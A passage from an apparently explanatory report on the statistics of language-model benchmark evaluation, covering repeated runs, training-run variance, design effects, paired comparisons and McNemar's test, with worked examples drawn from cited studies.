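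Repeated runs may be more dependent at temperature 0. Two requests processed under identical server conditions go through the same arithmetic and therefore get the same answer, so attempts sent together may agree more often than attempts sent at different hours. At a higher temperature, with a new seed for each attempt, the random draws are independent, which brings the runs closer to what the tests assume.

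Yuan and colleagues found that rounding also affects sampled answers. They measured how much a model's average accuracy differed between six setups. Much of the difference looks like ordinary sampling variation, although they attributed most of it to limited precision. For one model on AIME'24, the standard deviation between setups fell from 1.72 to 0.37 points when they averaged 64 runs per setup instead of 16. Rounding probably replaced one random draw with another, which makes a run impossible to replay but does not bias the average.

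### A check that uses the runs themselves

Evaluators can test part of the independence assumption with data they already have. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, the result of one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). If results on different problems are independent within a run, the variance of the run's score is the sum of these values divided by the square of the number of problems:

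variance of a run score = Σ p(1 − p) / N²

The evaluator estimates each p from the repeated attempts, calculates this value, and compares it with the observed variance of the run scores. Because each p is an estimate, the calculated value is slightly too low. Multiplying it by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of runs, corrects this.

In the invented benchmark of five problems, model A made four attempts at each problem and passed four, three, three, one and none of them, respectively. The values of p(1 − p) are 0, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0, which add up to 0.5625. Dividing by 25 and multiplying by 4/3 gives a variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of about 17 points. Model A's actual run scores of 60%, 60%, 40% and 60% have a standard deviation of 10 points. With only four runs, chance easily explains the difference.

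Bjarnason and colleagues published enough figures to apply the check to two of their agents. For each agent, they give the share of problems it would solve at least once in five attempts and the share it would solve all five times. The difference is the share on which five attempts would give mixed results. For a problem that the agent solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of mixed results is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, which equals 5q(1 − q) where q = p(1 − p). Since q cannot exceed 0.25, the share of mixed results limits the average of q to a narrow range, which gives the standard deviation expected if runs are independent.

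| Agent | Solved at least once in five | Solved five times in five | Standard deviation implied by independence | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 52.9% | 15.5% | 1.3 to 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 76.2% | 49.1% | 1.1 to 1.2 points | 1.1 points |

Both agents' scores varied about as much as independence predicts, even though Devstral-2 ran on its provider's servers, where the researchers could not control the load. But this evidence is weak, because with ten independent runs, the observed standard deviation would normally fall between 0.55 and 1.45 times the predicted one. A shared disturbance of 1 point per run would raise DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation only from about 1.35 to 1.7 points, well within that range.

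The check also misses some faults. A variance above the implied value means that results on different problems rise and fall together within a run, as they would if a slow server spoiled one whole run. Copying between runs does not have this effect. If a cache returned the first run's answers in all ten runs, the scores would not vary, but every estimated p would be 0 or 1, so the formula would also give zero and the check would pass. The check would also miss a disturbance that affected all ten runs equally.

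Evaluators have to deal with these cases when they design the experiment. They can turn off caching, look for answers that match word for word, and start every attempt in a fresh environment. They can also spread the runs over several days and compare the variation within and between days. If they alternate between the two models, a bad hour will affect both about equally. If they test model A in the morning and model B in the afternoon, they can't separate the difference between the models from the difference between the hours.

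### When reruns agree with each other but not with the original

A model's results can change far more over months than they vary within one set of runs. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, looked at 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of these could be run. The researchers repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and reproduced two in part and three not at all.

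One of the five had used GPT-4 to translate programs between programming languages and reported success on 85.5% of translations from Go. In 15 new runs, 95% of the results lay between 50.1% and 54.5%. An evaluator with only these 15 runs would have concluded that the score was about 52%, with little uncertainty. The interval described the new runs fairly, but it did not account for the effect of conditions that had changed since the original experiment.

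The cause of the gap is uncertain. The original study used an unspecified version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one, and they also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. The gap therefore does not prove that OpenAI silently changed a model. OpenAI promises that a model with a fixed version number will not change in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has clearly shown how far this holds in practice.

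Another of the five studies originally found that adding certain information to the prompt improved summaries of program code. When the study was repeated with the version of GPT-3.5 that was still available, the addition helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. Running both sides of a comparison on the same day protects against model drift only if the drift affects both sides equally, which it did not here.

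Reproducing a result also means little if the new runs vary widely. In a study of security flaws, about two-thirds of the original values fell within the range of the new runs, but some of those ranges were wide. For one prompt, the share of the model's warnings that were correct varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so almost any plausible original value would have counted as reproduced.

### What rerunning leaves out

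For a language model, the equivalent of restarting a search algorithm would be retraining the model from scratch. Repeated runs of a finished model all depend on the same training run, so they share the effects of any randomness in it.

Older tests of machine learning methods involved retraining, because the models were small, but independence was still a problem. In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. To compare two learning algorithms, the researcher applies a t-test to the ten differences between their scores. But any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts, so an unusual group of examples affects most of the ten results together.

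Thomas Dietterich showed in 1998 that t-tests on such overlapping data find differences too often when none exist. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, whose journal version followed in 2003, objected that most tests in use ignored the variability due to the choice of training set. They proposed a correction. The ordinary t-test takes the variance of the average difference to be s²/m, where s² is the variance of the m individual differences. The corrected test, as digimatchem's *corrected_resampled_ttest* implements it, uses

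(1/m + n_test/n_train) × s²

where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. With ten folds the ratio is 1/9, so the variance is (1/10 + 1/9) × s², about 2.11 times the ordinary value. The standard error is therefore √2.11, or 1.45, times larger. A t-statistic of 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.03, shrinks to 1.7, with a p-value of about 0.12.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits, so it is only approximate for ten folds. The second term matters most for large models because it does not depend on m. Repeating the procedure with ten new divisions of the data would give 100 differences, and the ordinary formula would cut the variance by a factor of ten. The corrected variance could never fall below s²/9, because the data stay the same.

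If a developer trains a model once and reruns it m times, the average score estimates the training method's expected score with variance T + R/m, where T is the variance between training runs and R is the variance between reruns of a trained model. More reruns reduce only R/m, and T cannot be estimated from a single training run.

### How much training runs differ

Before large language models, researchers could train a model enough times to measure this directly. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, took five tasks, including image recognition and two language tasks, and varied one source of chance at a time, using 200 seeds for each. The choice of data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Automatic searches for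 good training settings caused about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on the same benchmarks.

Much of the variation from the choice of data came from small test sets. A formula that treated each test answer as an independent coin toss predicted this variation well. Anyone who varied only the starting numbers, as was usual, therefore missed the largest source of error in these experiments.

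Sellam and colleagues extended the question to language models using their 25 copies of BERT. In a case study on gender bias, their resampling method could measure effects that a single copy might not have revealed.

For models that generate text, the broadest set of repeated training runs is in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At most sizes, accuracy was similar from seed to seed. At the largest size, the training error suddenly jumped in two of the ten runs, and the finished models scored clearly worse than the other eight. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, because most runs lie close together and a few lie far away. A sample of three runs could easily include no such failures.

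Training runs with similar scores also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only about 0.5 between training runs of the same model. Two runs can therefore reach the same accuracy by solving partly different problems, so a claim that a method helps with particular problems is less secure than a claim about its overall score.

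Repeated training runs of larger models can agree closely on some measures and differ on others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three training runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a group of benchmarks. Training first on artificial text raised the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a separate grammar test, the effect of the same method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have made the method look either harmful or helpful. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tested a similar idea on smaller models in several languages, found cases where the same setup gained in some of its three training runs and lost in others.

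Reinforcement learning, which trains a finished model further by rewarding good answers, shows an even wider spread. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds and calculates that confirming a 2-point gain would take about 99 training runs per method. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports less than 0.5 points for a coding model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the scores of three nearly identical training runs of a coding agent had standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0 points on two groups of benchmarks, and most of the spread on individual benchmarks came from the evaluation rather than the training.

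These figures are too few and too different to give a general value. The last two studies used only three training runs per setup. If the results follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.5 points measured over three training runs is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.3 to 3 points.

### Whether checkpoints can stand in for training runs

*Signal and Noise* tests whether the variation among a model's last checkpoints can substitute for repeated training runs, which take more compute. On one set of science questions, the scores of the final 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters spanned 1.7 points. For comparison, the researchers trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different initial weights and ten with the data in a different order.

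Benchmarks on which scores varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between separate training runs. The R², which measures how closely two quantities follow each other on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for runs with different starting numbers and 0.86 for runs with different data order. This is good evidence that checkpoints can be used to identify noisy benchmarks, which was the purpose of the study. It does not show that the two kinds of variation are equally large, because the R² would be 1 even if training runs always varied three times as much as checkpoints.

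The distinction matters when someone uses the checkpoint figure in a significance test. *What Broke & Why* rejects this use and accepts only the spread across separate training runs for deciding how many runs a claim needs. The checkpoints of a healthy training run are all healthy, so they also cannot reveal the risk that a run will fail, as two did in PolyPythias.

### What one training run can support

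Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore the variation between training runs, because the provider will serve the same copy that the evaluator tested.

Claims about a training method depend on how much results vary between training runs. Developers who can afford only one run per method can estimate this variation from smaller models, but it is unclear whether the estimate will be too high or too low. In PolyPythias, the failures occurred only at the largest size, while in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger model varied less.

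They can also look for the same effect in many different settings. If a method beats its alternative in eight out of eight settings, with separate training runs in each, luck alone would produce that result only once in 256 times. This is evidence about the direction of the effect across those settings, but the size of the gain in any one of them remains uncertain. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* uses this kind of argument to support its main explanation, since most of its configurations were trained only once.

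Small models are cheap enough to train several times. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of preparing web pages as training data, training five 400-million-parameter models with each. Models trained with the new method averaged 0.154 on a combined benchmark score, compared with 0.142 for the older method, and all five scored higher than any of the older method's models. Each result comes from a separate training run with its own seed, so Arcuri and Briand's assumption of independence is reasonable here, and an exact U-test gives a p-value of 0.008. The researchers did not repeat the larger training runs because of the cost, so at those sizes the comparison still depends on one model per method.

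## Why attempts at the same problem cannot be pooled

An evaluator who runs a model five times on each of 100 problems gets 500 pass-or-fail results. Calculating the standard error as if these were 500 coin tosses would be wrong, even if the runs were independent, because the five attempts at each problem share its difficulty. A model that passes a problem once will probably pass it again, so a second attempt adds less information than an attempt at a new problem.

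Arcuri and Briand's procedure avoids the mistake by analysing one program at a time. The mistake arises when an evaluator combines many problems into one score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation (a single response) from the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). It uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing repeated responses as if each came from a separate participant.

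### The variance of a score

Suppose a model passes a given problem with probability p on each attempt. Its pass rate over R attempts will differ from p by luck, with a variance of p(1 − p)/R. If the evaluator had drawn a different problem, p itself would also have been different. Let b be the variance of p from problem to problem (the between-problem variance), and let w be the average of p(1 − p) over problems (the within-problem variance). The two sources add up, so the pass rate on a randomly drawn problem has a variance of b + w/R. The score averages N such problems, which divides the variance by N:

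variance of the score = (b + w/R) / N

Miller derives the same result from the law of total variance. More attempts per problem reduce only w/R, while more problems reduce both parts.

For the fixed-benchmark target, the problems cannot change, so b drops out and the variance is w/(NR).

One attempt at a randomly drawn problem passes with probability m, the model's expected score, so the variance of its result is m(1 − m), which must equal b + w. An evaluator who pools all NR attempts, treating them as independent, therefore calculates a third value for the variance, (b + w)/(NR).

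For example, suppose a model passes half of all problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its expected score is 50%, w is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and b is 0.4² = 0.16. With 100 problems and five attempts at each, the three calculations give:

| Calculation | Variance | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-benchmark target | 0.09/500 | 1.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| Pooled attempts | 0.25/500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
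| New-problem target | (0.16 + 0.09/5)/100 | 4.2 points | ±8.3 points |

The pooled margin is too wide for these 100 problems and too narrow for new ones.

With one attempt per problem, the pooled formula and the new-problem formula are both (b + w)/N, so the ordinary standard error of a single run is correct for new problems. The pooled margin becomes too narrow only when the evaluator counts repeated attempts as extra observations, and the discrepancy grows with every run. After 100 runs, the pooled margin would have shrunk to ±1.0 point, while the correct margin for new problems would still be ±7.9 points.

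### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between problems, b/(b + w). It is also the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. In the example it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Dividing the correct variance for new problems by the pooled variance gives the factor by which pooling understates it:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation

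*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this quantity to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56. The 500 attempts therefore contain as much information as about 140 independent ones (500/3.56), and the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 1.9 (√3.56).

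By the same formula, the attempts at one problem are never worth more than 1/(intraclass correlation) independent attempts, however large R is. In the example, this limit is 1.56. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the same effect when models rated each item ten times. On one dataset, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. For the model with the least correlated ratings, 20 ratings would be worth 1.89, and the limit is 1.99.

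### Estimating the two parts from data

In the invented benchmark of five problems, model A made four attempts on each problem and passed 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0 of them, so its pass rates were 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average of p(1 − p) over these rates is 0.1125. Multiplying it by R/(R − 1), here 4/3, corrects for using estimated rates and gives w = 0.15.

The variance among the five pass rates is 0.169, but some of this spread comes from luck in the four attempts at each problem. Subtracting that part, w/R = 0.0375, leaves b = 0.131. The intraclass correlation is then 0.47 and the design effect 2.4, so model A's 20 attempts provide about as much information as eight independent ones. With so few problems, these estimates are very rough. The subtraction can produce a negative b if the problems differ little in difficulty. With a single attempt per problem, the evaluator cannot separate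 b from w, because every pass rate is 0 or 1.

An evaluator who needs only the interval for new problems can skip this calculation and instead average the attempts at each problem, then calculate the ordinary standard error of the N averages, as Miller recommends. This works because the variance among the averages already includes both b and w/R. For model A, the standard error is √(0.169/5), or about 18 points, while pooling would give about 11.

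*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a software engineering study of language models that edit code, applies this approach to a comparison of two conditions. It defines the intraclass correlation for the differences between them and bases its smallest detectable effect on the number of tasks, not trials.

### What the error amounts to in practice

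In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the variance for 16 models. They took the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted each model's Python solutions to the site's automatic judge. An attempt passed only if the judge accepted it. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. One model returned no answer to one problem, so they dropped that problem for every model, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 attempts.

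For the detailed prompt, each model has 495 attempts. The researchers calculated a pooled interval from these and compared it with an interval for each target. For new problems, they used a two-level bootstrap, which redraws the problems and then redraws the attempts within each problem. For the fixed benchmark, they used the variance w/(NR). Three of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Score | Intraclass correlation | Width for these problems | Pooled width | Width for new problems |
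|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 4.4 points | 6.9 points | 13.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 4.1 points | 8.6 points | 18.2 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 1.9 points | 8.4 points | 18.6 points |

In the median model, the 95% interval for new problems was 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one, and the pooled interval was 1.96 times as wide as the one for the fixed benchmark. These medians leave out two of the 16 models, whose settings the researchers could not keep consistent. The median intraclass correlation of 0.744 implies almost the same factors. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98, and its square root is 1.99.

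Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 benchmarks for each of three models, so they knew the true scores. The pooled interval contained the true score on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, while the two-level bootstrap interval contained it about 95% of the time. For the fixed benchmark, the pooled interval was so wide that it almost always contained the true score.

### Twelve unresolved pairs

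The researchers then ranked the 16 models and compared each with its neighbour, using the same redrawn problems for both. In 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, they could not tell the models apart at the 95% level. The models in the other three pairs were 7 to 8 points apart. The 12 pairs included both neighbouring pairs in the top three, where the models scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first in only 57% of the redrawn benchmarks.

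For neighbouring models, Zhou and colleagues' own figures do not support their argument that pooled intervals would have made the leaderboard look more certain than it was. An analyst who ran an ordinary unpaired test with the pooled standard errors would get margins of about 4 to 6 points for a difference and would separate only the same three pairs. Pooling makes the margin too small, but the unpaired test happens to cancel that error here by making the margin too large, because it does not account for both models facing the same problems.

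The 12 unresolved pairs are therefore good evidence that 99 problems are too few to rank models that perform similarly, but they do not show how much pooling distorts a ranking.

### How much repetition can gain

Comparing the variance of a score after one run with its variance after infinitely many gives the most that repetition can achieve:

ceiling = (b + w)/b = 1 + w/b

This ceiling is the reciprocal of the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues found a median ceiling of 1.34, with a range from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. At the median, unlimited repetition would shrink the interval for new problems by only 14%, since 1/√1.34 is 0.86. Five runs already shrink it by about 11%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval could shrink by at most 23%.

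The ceilings are low because a model's attempts at the same problem usually had the same result. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, which leaves little random variation for repetition to average out.

A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would gain more from repeated attempts. In a hypothetical example from Miller, a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1/12, w is 1/6, and the ceiling is 3. Two attempts per problem would cut the variance by a third, and four would cut it by half.

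The ceiling also depends on temperature. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, while evaluations that give a model several attempts per problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. Attempts at the same problem usually differ more at higher temperatures, so w and the ceiling would probably be higher.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Since b + w equals m(1 − m), a change that removes w without changing the average score must add the same amount to b. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes w but raises b from 1/12 to 1/4. Only more problems can then reduce the uncertainty that more attempts could have averaged out.

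Zhou and colleagues give several other limits to their results:

- They took the newest problems instead of drawing a random sample from a defined population. Treating b as sampling error is therefore an idealisation, and they did not check for contamination.
- About 7% of attempts failed because they exceeded the judge's time limit. The judge's timing varies, so identical code might pass on another submission, which makes w look larger than the model's own variation.
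- Their model assumes that attempts at one problem are independent once its difficulty is given. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between the five sets of requests, but this check would miss a cache that returned the same answer five times.
- They tested only single answers, with no tools or repeated feedback.

Within these limits, the median was fairly stable. It was 1.29 with the minimal prompt, and it mostly stayed between 1.25 and 1.44 in random subsets of 50 problems. The figures for individual models varied much more, so the median is a poor guide to any one of them. An evaluator can roughly estimate the ceiling for a particular model from a pilot of two or three runs. Whether further runs are worth paying for depends on how much a new problem costs compared with another attempt.

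The ceiling of 1.34 applies to the score of one model. In a paired comparison, b is the variance of the difference between two models' success probabilities, which is small if the same problems are hard for both. Repetition can then help much more. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from variation in answers. The variance from answers was therefore typically more than four times as large, which puts the ceiling above 5. Zhou and colleagues' result therefore does not imply that repeated runs hardly matter when comparing two models.

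### A recalculation for HumanEval

Ortin's demonstration shows how far apart the two targets can be when an evaluator makes many runs. Ortin compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the 164 problems of HumanEval, using a temperature of 2.0 to make the random variation easy to see. The software added runs, with a minimum of 30, until the 95% interval for each model's average score was at most 1 point wide. Gemini needed 30 runs and Qwen-Coder 67.

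Ortin did not pool the attempts. The interval for Qwen-Coder comes from the spread of its 67 run scores, and its margin of about ±0.5 points is correct for the fixed-benchmark target that Ortin declares.

The published figures are enough to estimate a margin for new problems too. All the runs used the same problems, so if results on different problems are independent within a run, the variance of the run scores is w/N. For Qwen-Coder, the standard deviation of the run scores was 2.04 points, so w = 164 × 0.0204² = 0.068. Its average score was 82.4%, so b + w = 0.824 × 0.176 = 0.145, which leaves b = 0.077. The variance for new problems is then (0.077 + 0.068/67)/164, and the 95% margin is ±4.3 points. The same steps for Gemini give:

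| | Qwen-Coder | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 67 | 30 |
| Average score | 82.4% | 93.4% |
| Standard deviation of run scores | 2.04 points | 1.10 points |
| Within-problem variance, w | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| Between-problem variance, b | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 95% margin, these 164 problems | ±0.5 points | ±0.4 points |
| 95% margin, new problems | ±4.3 points | ±3.2 points |

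A single run of Qwen-Coder would have had a margin of error of ±5.8 points for new problems. The other 66 runs reduced it to ±4.3, and infinitely many would reduce it only to ±4.2. If Ortin had applied the same stopping rule to new problems, with the same unlimited budget, the software would never have stopped. Pooling all 10,988 attempts would have given a margin of ±0.7 points, about a sixth of the correct width for new problems.

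Ortin's conclusion that Gemini did better still holds for new problems. The difference was 11.0 points, with a reported interval of 10.3 to 11.6. For new problems, the unpaired margin of error is √(4.3² + 3.2²), or about 5 points, which widens the interval to about 6 to 16 points. A paired analysis would probably narrow the interval, but it would need results for each problem.

The conclusion holds even if results within a run are not independent. If something like a slow server had shifted whole runs up or down, it would account for part of the 2.04 points, so w would be smaller and b larger. But b cannot exceed m(1 − m), and even at that maximum for both models, the margin for the difference would be about 7 points, well below 11. The calculation does assume that HumanEval's problems resemble random draws from the population the evaluator cares about.

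If the models had scored closer together, the conclusion would have depended on whether it was about these 164 problems or about new ones. A gap of 3 points would have been clearly significant for the 164 problems, where the margin was ±0.6 points, and also in the run-level U-test. For new problems, the unpaired margin of ±5.3 points would have been too wide to tell which model was better.

### Many tests of one program

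The same question about the unit of analysis arises when one attempt produces many results. Suppose a benchmark asks an agent to write 100 command-line programs, with one attempt at each. The evaluator runs each program with 50 test inputs for each of its four commands, and checks the output and any changes to files. This produces 20,000 test executions from only 100 programs.

The 200 tests of one tool share the same code. If the agent forgets to declare a software library that the tool needs, the tool will not install and all 200 tests will fail. If 40% of the tests pass overall and the tools' scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error based on 100 tools is ±6.9 points. Treating the 20,000 executions as independent would give a margin of only ±0.7 points.

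A study can report a large number of tests without overstating the certainty of its results. The evaluator may average the test results for each command, then the command scores for each tool, and finally the tool scores. Each tool then contributes one score, which makes the tool the unit of analysis. The number of tests is a problem only if the error bars or significance tests use the number of test executions as the sample size, so anyone assessing the study has to check how it calculates its scores and error bars before objecting.

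Running more tests measures more accurately how well a particular program works, but it doesn't show what the agent would write on a second attempt. To estimate w, the evaluator would have to ask the agent to write each tool again. Even without those repeats, a margin calculated from the 100 tools' scores already allows for variation between attempts, just as the ordinary standard error does for a single run of pass-or-fail problems.

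*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) shows how large the correction can be in a real benchmark. It tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, using several thousand questions derived from a set of rules, about 45 questions per rule. Questions under the same rule are variants of each other, and their intraclass correlation averaged 0.90 across 30 models. The design effect was about 40, so the full set provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model that scored 75%, the correction widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

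## Comparing two models on the same problems

Most of the uncertainty about how a model would score on new problems comes from which problems the benchmark happens to include. Harder problems lower every model's score. When two models attempt the same problems, much of this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so an evaluator can estimate the gap between them more precisely than either score.

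### Why shared difficulty cancels

Let A and B be the two models' results on a randomly drawn problem. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If A and B are the two models' results on a problem, each measured from its own average, then the square of A − B is A² + B² − 2AB. Averaging each part over the problems gives the three terms. The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when the two results tend to rise and fall together. If the models attempted separate sets of problems, the covariance would be zero and the variances would add.

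Miller gives the standard treatment for language models. On any one problem, the luck in A's attempt is unrelated to the luck in B's, so the covariance between their scores equals the covariance between their chances of success. That covariance is positive if the same problems are hard for both models. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem and calculating the standard error from the N differences.

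In the invented benchmark of five problems, model A's pass rates were 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and model B's were 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The variances of these rates are 0.169 and 0.144, so the unpaired standard error of the 15-point gap in their averages is √((0.169 + 0.144)/5), or 25 points. The differences between the models on each problem are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.05, so the paired standard error is √(0.05/5), or 10 points. Problems 1 and 5 cause most of the spread in each model's rates, but the two models had the same pass rate on each of these problems.

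If both models' results have the same variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − r. In an example with a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12 for each model, Miller says that pairing reduces the variance by a third. The formula gives a reduction of half, because the paired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not Miller's 1/9. Miller also used 1/9 to estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 problems. With 1/12, the estimate is about 727.

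Evaluators can also reduce the random variation in the difference between two models' scores by giving both models the same random numbers for choosing tokens, as in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). Two identical models would then write identical answers instead of differing by chance. Each model's expected score stays the same, but the covariance between the scores usually rises. In experiments on three benchmarks, including HumanEval, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. It should help most with similar models, such as a model and its compressed version. The models must share a token vocabulary, and the evaluator must control the random numbers.

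### McNemar's test on 500 problems

Suppose two models each attempt 500 problems once:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 275 | 40 |
| A fails | 25 | 160 |

A scores 63% and B 60%. On 435 problems they have the same result, which is no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 65. If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. In 65 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √65, or 8.1, so

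z = (40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) = 1.86

An unpaired analysis of the same scores gives a standard error of √((0.63 × 0.37 + 0.60 × 0.40)/500), or 3.1 points, and a z of 1.0. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap is −0.1 to 6.1 points with pairing and −3.0 to 9.0 without it.

The exact p-value comes from the binomial distribution, as *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) sets out. It is 0.082, the probability that 65 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25 in either direction. The normal approximation gives 0.063. Both are above 0.05, though a split of 41 to 24 would have given an exact p-value just below it.

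These figures apply to how the models would compare on new problems. If each model gave the same answers every time it was run, A's lead on these 500 problems would be certain, but the p-value would still be 0.082. McNemar's test is therefore too conservative for comparing the models on this fixed benchmark, because it treats consistent differences between them as chance.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. It counts only splits in the expected direction, which in the example would halve the p-value to 0.041 and make the result significant. An evaluator can use it only if they decided before seeing the results to look for a loss in that one model.

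Evaluators sometimes ignore pairing to be cautious. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), for example, treats some paired results as independent and accepts wider intervals. This is cautious when claiming that one model is better, but when checking that compression has done no harm, an overly wide interval can hide real damage. Kübler and colleagues consider a compressed model that scores about 50% and disagrees with the original on about 10% of problems. Ignoring the pairing in that case would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their tests, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points across several benchmarks, with a one-sided paired p-value of about 0.00002.

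Problems on which the models agree have no effect on the test. Adding 500 problems that both models solve would halve the gap to 1.5 points but leave z at 1.86. When the only goal is to detect a loss of accuracy, Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest dropping problems on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They cut MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, by almost half and kept most of the disagreements, though a score on the shortened set no longer measures general accuracy.

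### Overlapping intervals

Published intervals usually describe each model separately, so readers cannot see the effect of pairing. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, asked 14 models to write unit tests (short programs that check a piece of code) for 3,642 functions in five programming languages. For functions in the Rust language, with the surrounding file in the prompt, the two leading models had these results:

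| Model | Tests that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21.2% | 18.6% to 23.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 15.5% to 20.4% |

The intervals overlap, but McNemar's test gives a z of 3.2 and a p-value of 0.0013.

Separate intervals can overlap even when an unpaired test finds a significant difference, as in Miller's MATH example. Here, an unpaired test does not find one. Combining the two published intervals gives a margin of about 3.6 points for the difference, which is wider than the 3.2-point gap, and a p-value of about 0.08. Only the problem-by-problem results show how consistently Claude did better. Le Quang and colleagues describe their p-values as corrected for multiple comparisons, but their test statistic gives 0.0013 without any correction. Correcting for all 90 of their comparisons would raise it considerably.

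*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the same remedy to a much smaller sample of 30 legal cases, on which six models had overlapping intervals. The two comparisons most important to its argument both had exact McNemar p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after correction for the number of model pairs.

*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, reports a paired p-value of 0.45 for GPT-5.5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing proofs, but does not conclude that the two models are equivalent. To claim equivalence, the interval must lie entirely inside a margin chosen in advance. *Answer First, Reason Later* uses a rule of this kind and classes an interval as inconclusive if it includes zero and extends beyond 3 points on either side. The 500-problem example would also be inconclusive, because B could be 6 points worse.

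### Which test fits which data

The table gives the p-value from each test for the 500-problem example. The tests disagree mainly because two of them ignore the pairing.

| Test | Data | What it assumes | Use with repeated attempts | p-value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
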